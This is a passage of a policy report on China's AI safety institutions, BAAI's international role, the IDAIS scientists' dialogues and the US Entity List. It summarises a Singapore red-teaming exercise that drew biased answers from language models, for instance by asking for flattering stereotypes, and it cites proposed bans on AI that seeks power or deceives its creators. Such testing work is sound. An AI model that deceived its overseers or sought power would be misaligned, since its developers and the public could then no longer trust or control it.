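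CAICT's priorities also differ from Shanghai AI Lab's. In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it judged the risk very severe but unlikely soon. The report didn't discuss biological or nuclear weapons. Regulators seem to focus even less on frontier risks. China has security assessments for generative AI, but according to Alvin Wang Graylin, Triolo's co-author, the authorities' main concern is whether a model's output follows the state's content rules.

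Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek was not among the signatories when CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025. This shows that a leading developer could stay off the list, though not that DeepSeek had rejected the commitments' content. CAICT could still publish ratings for two DeepSeek models that same month because the models were already public.

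A law could make testing compulsory. In an interview summarized by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. According to AI Safety in China, a comprehensive AI law did not appear to be an urgent priority in late 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission promised in November 2026 to speed up AI legislation, but that promise doesn't give BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, Beijing-AISI or CAICT any power to test a company's model.

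Before that promise, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of a model AI law, proposed letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of especially dangerous systems. The central government would still need someone to identify those systems.

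## Who represents China abroad, and what can BAAI still do there?

CnAISDA is China's main contact for foreign AI safety institutes, and Tsinghua professors do much of the talking on its behalf. BAAI had foreign partnerships before CnAISDA existed, but by 2026 other Chinese institutions had taken over several of its roles. In March 2025 the US government also put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organizations it names but doesn't forbid people to talk to them.

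### CnAISDA's work abroad

At its launch in Paris, CnAISDA shared a six-point initiative on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. It calls for:

1. a global framework with the United Nations at its centre, in which AI safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice;
2. joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organized crime;
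3. scientific agreement on risks and red lines, with early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks;
4. more sharing of information about standards, regulation and research;
5. international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks;
6. help for developing countries, including platforms for safety testing.

An early warning threshold is a point at which people should act before a system becomes unacceptably dangerous. The initiative doesn't propose any thresholds or say who should set them. The word "threshold" is also missing from the Chinese text, which asks only for early warnings about such systems. The difference may just be loose translation, but foreign readers shouldn't assume that the Chinese side has agreed to fixed limits.

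The initiative also says that the world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This is hard to reconcile with publishing powerful models for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do. In her article on the launch, Fu Ying, CnAISDA's public champion, accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find.

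CnAISDA's next big appearance was at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025. *Live* (2025), a broadcast by the Chinese state network CGTN, presented CnAISDA's public forum there under the theme "AI Development and Security". According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA hosted several well-attended panels on technical verification and the systemic risks of AI agents, with foreign experts taking part. These ideas were probably new to many in the audience.

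On 18 July 2026, during the next WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue on testing, standards and cooperation. The Institute for AI International Governance reported more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao opened the meeting and named misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion" as three kinds of frontier risk. Xue Lan and Xu Wei, also from Tsinghua, spoke about assessing national AI capabilities and about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a "maturity model" for grading safety capabilities.

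The report names no speaker from BAAI, but this is weak evidence of BAAI's standing. A Tsinghua institute that co-hosted the dialogue wrote the report, which names only four speakers. None is from Peking University, CAICT or the Institute of Automation either, and people from any of these institutions may have joined the discussion.

### BAAI's own channels

BAAI brought foreign safety researchers to Beijing through its annual conference long before CnAISDA existed. BAAI still holds the conference, but it is unclear whether the safety forums of 2023 and 2024 continued in 2025 and 2026.

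The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) gave BAAI its most prominent role. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in 2023. FAR.AI, an American research organization, describes its part in that meeting in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has hosted each meeting since then with local partners.

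| Meeting | Hosts | Signatories from BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation | Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum and BAAI | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab | None |
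| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Unclear |

FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names BAAI as the partner for the Beijing meeting. The scientists there wanted to ban the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The next day they presented these red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, reports that the officials were enthusiastic. The later Venice meeting discussed early warning thresholds. Yao, Xue and Fu signed the statements from both meetings, so these dialogues are a likely source of the wording CnAISDA used in Paris five months after the Venice meeting. If so, BAAI helped shape China's message on catastrophic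 risk before CnAISDA existed.

International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories for the Shanghai meeting, who include staff of Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT but nobody from BAAI. Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI, signed the first three statements but isn't on the list either. Organizers in Shanghai may have invited more people from their own circles, so BAAI's absence may have nothing to do with American sanctions.

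The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the meeting's statement. The signatories expected that within a year people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They called for pre-release testing under a legal agreement, "rather than voluntary commitments alone", and urged the leading AI powers to develop their own capacity to test for these dangers. Tsinghua remains close to the organizers. The Safe AI Forum's chief executive took a delegation to Yao's AI college at Tsinghua a month before the meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

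BAAI also did practical testing with a foreign government agency. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming exercise with partner institutes from nine Asian countries, with BAAI as the Chinese partner. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology posed as ordinary users and questioned four language models in English and their own languages, looking for cultural stereotypes. In half a day they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86% of them after a single prompt. One effective method was to ask for a flattering stereotype, such as which Chinese city is the richest.

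This was real cooperation on testing, but it had little to do with catastrophic risk, and it didn't continue with BAAI. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, on whether AI apps leak private data, with participants from 14 countries. The Chinese partner was Concordia AI. Of the nine countries in the first exercise, only China and Japan had a different partner in the second. Japan's new partner was its official safety institute, but IMDA didn't choose China's official counterpart, CnAISDA.

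BAAI's small part in the World Internet Conference's safety reports didn't continue in 2026 either, although the programme behind the reports did. Zeng helps to lead that programme, and Beijing-AISI co-organized it. On 20 March 2026, Zeng chaired a symposium in Beijing where more than 50 experts discussed the framework of that year's report (World Internet Conference, 2026).

### The US Entity List

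BAAI's listing took effect on 25 March 2025. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses BAAI and a company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, of acquiring and trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernization. It also says that the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes.

The notice doesn't say which of the two organizations made the chips, and it gives no details of any purchase or military customer. It lists both at addresses on the same floor of the same Beijing building, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. To list an organization, US officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities against American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from several government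 departments can approve the listing by majority vote.

BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and demanded that Washington withdraw it, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). BAAI described itself as a private non-profit institution, although it receives state funding. It also pointed to its participation in international safety dialogues and the roughly 200 models it had released publicly, as Cheng reported for China Daily in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025). This shows that much of BAAI's work is open, but it doesn't refute the accusation, since a laboratory can publish models and also do military work. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter.

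Anyone sending BAAI items covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. The rules cover software and technical information as well as hardware. They also apply outside the United States, to American items re-exported from other countries and to some foreign-made products, so a European institute may need an American licence to send chips to BAAI. The notice treats BAAI slightly less strictly than the ten organizations it adds besides BAAI and Wisdom Technology. Those ten face a "policy of denial", whereas BAAI faces a "presumption of denial", which an applicant can at least try to overcome.

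Despite the listing, American companies may still deal with listed organizations and buy from them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025). Joint research is also possible if it counts as "fundamental research", whose results the researchers are free to publish. But a partner may still need a licence for the data or software that goes into the project. Showing restricted source code to a BAAI employee visiting the United States can also require a licence.

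Foreign partners may be more cautious than the law requires. The bureau treats any transaction with a listed organization as a "red flag" and advises companies to proceed carefully. *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*, from the US national laboratory Berkeley Lab, includes visits, foreign collaboration and even guest lectures among the activities the lab reviews. A lecture based on published work transfers nothing that needs a licence, but a researcher might decide the lecture isn't worth the paperwork. AI Frontiers points out that the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI and expects the listing to have a "chilling effect".

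The timing fits this prediction. BAAI's known work with IDAIS and Singapore came before the listing, and other Chinese institutions took its place afterwards. But the listing doesn't appear as a reason in accounts of these events, and there are other plausible explanations. Singapore's second exercise covered a different subject, and IDAIS had moved to a city with its own big AI laboratory. The listing probably made BAAI a less attractive partner, but it's hard to say how much it affected any particular change.

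### WAICO and the US–China talks

At WAIC 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's support for a new world organization for AI cooperation. One prediction made that September was that the organization would replace CnAISDA. In July 2026, 29 states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. CnAISDA held its closed-door dialogue in Shanghai the same month, and according to the report on the dialogue, CnAISDA would continue "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes.

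The prediction was therefore wrong, at least at first. The dialogue is not strong evidence about the longer term, since its hosts may have planned it well before WAICO was founded. The two bodies' different jobs are a better reason to doubt the prediction. WAICO's members are states, whereas CnAISDA is a group of Chinese institutions that gives foreign safety institutes someone to talk to. An organization of 29 governments can't easily represent China in those conversations.

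WAICO could still take over some of what CnAISDA proposed in Paris, especially help for developing countries. It may also get more attention from China's leaders. Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at WAIC 2026, and DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference describes the event as a crucial chance for Beijing to promote its own model of global AI development. CnAISDA might then remain a technical contact point with little political weight, much as it is now.

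The United States and China also agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. BAAI, CnAISDA, Beijing-AISI, Shanghai AI Lab and WAICO have no publicly known role in them, though their experts may still advise officials in private. Tsinghua seems the most likely source of such advice, because Fu's security-policy centre there has long held unofficial dialogues on AI with American think tanks. BAAI would be an awkward choice, since the United States accuses it of helping the Chinese military.

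### An illustrative example

If a European safety institute wanted an official dialogue with China, a joint test of an AI model, and Chinese signatures on a scientists' statement about AI risk, no single Chinese institution would be the right contact for all three.

The European institute should write to CnAISDA at Tsinghua about the dialogue. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* could reasonably recommend BAAI for international cooperation, but China now has a body for this purpose. BAAI's membership of CnAISDA shouldn't prevent the conversation, because the export restrictions on BAAI don't automatically extend to the network or its other members. The institute should still check whether any of those members are on the list. If it wants a binding agreement, it will also need to talk to a ministry, since CnAISDA has no known power to commit the government.

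Shanghai AI Lab is the most natural partner for a test of frontier risks, because it has published results on them and has used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's safety institute. CAICT would suit a project on industry standards, and Beijing-AISI has its own broad set of tests. BAAI could help with an exercise like Singapore's, where people question models and publish what they find.

The Entity List matters most if the institute chooses BAAI for this test. If the project needs American chips, unpublished model weights or restricted software, sending any of these to BAAI could require a licence that US officials would probably refuse. Making the project fully open might avoid some of this problem, but openness is hardest for the most dangerous subjects. Researchers who test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon have good reason to keep their questions and results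 private, and research with such publication limits doesn't count as fundamental research under the US rules.

For the statement, the institute could approach the Safe AI Forum, which brings together prominent Chinese and foreign scientists through IDAIS. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin would be obvious people to ask, and Huang Tiejun or Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI could also sign, as both did in 2024. Signing a statement alongside a BAAI scientist doesn't require an export licence, though an American signatory's employer might want to review the draft.
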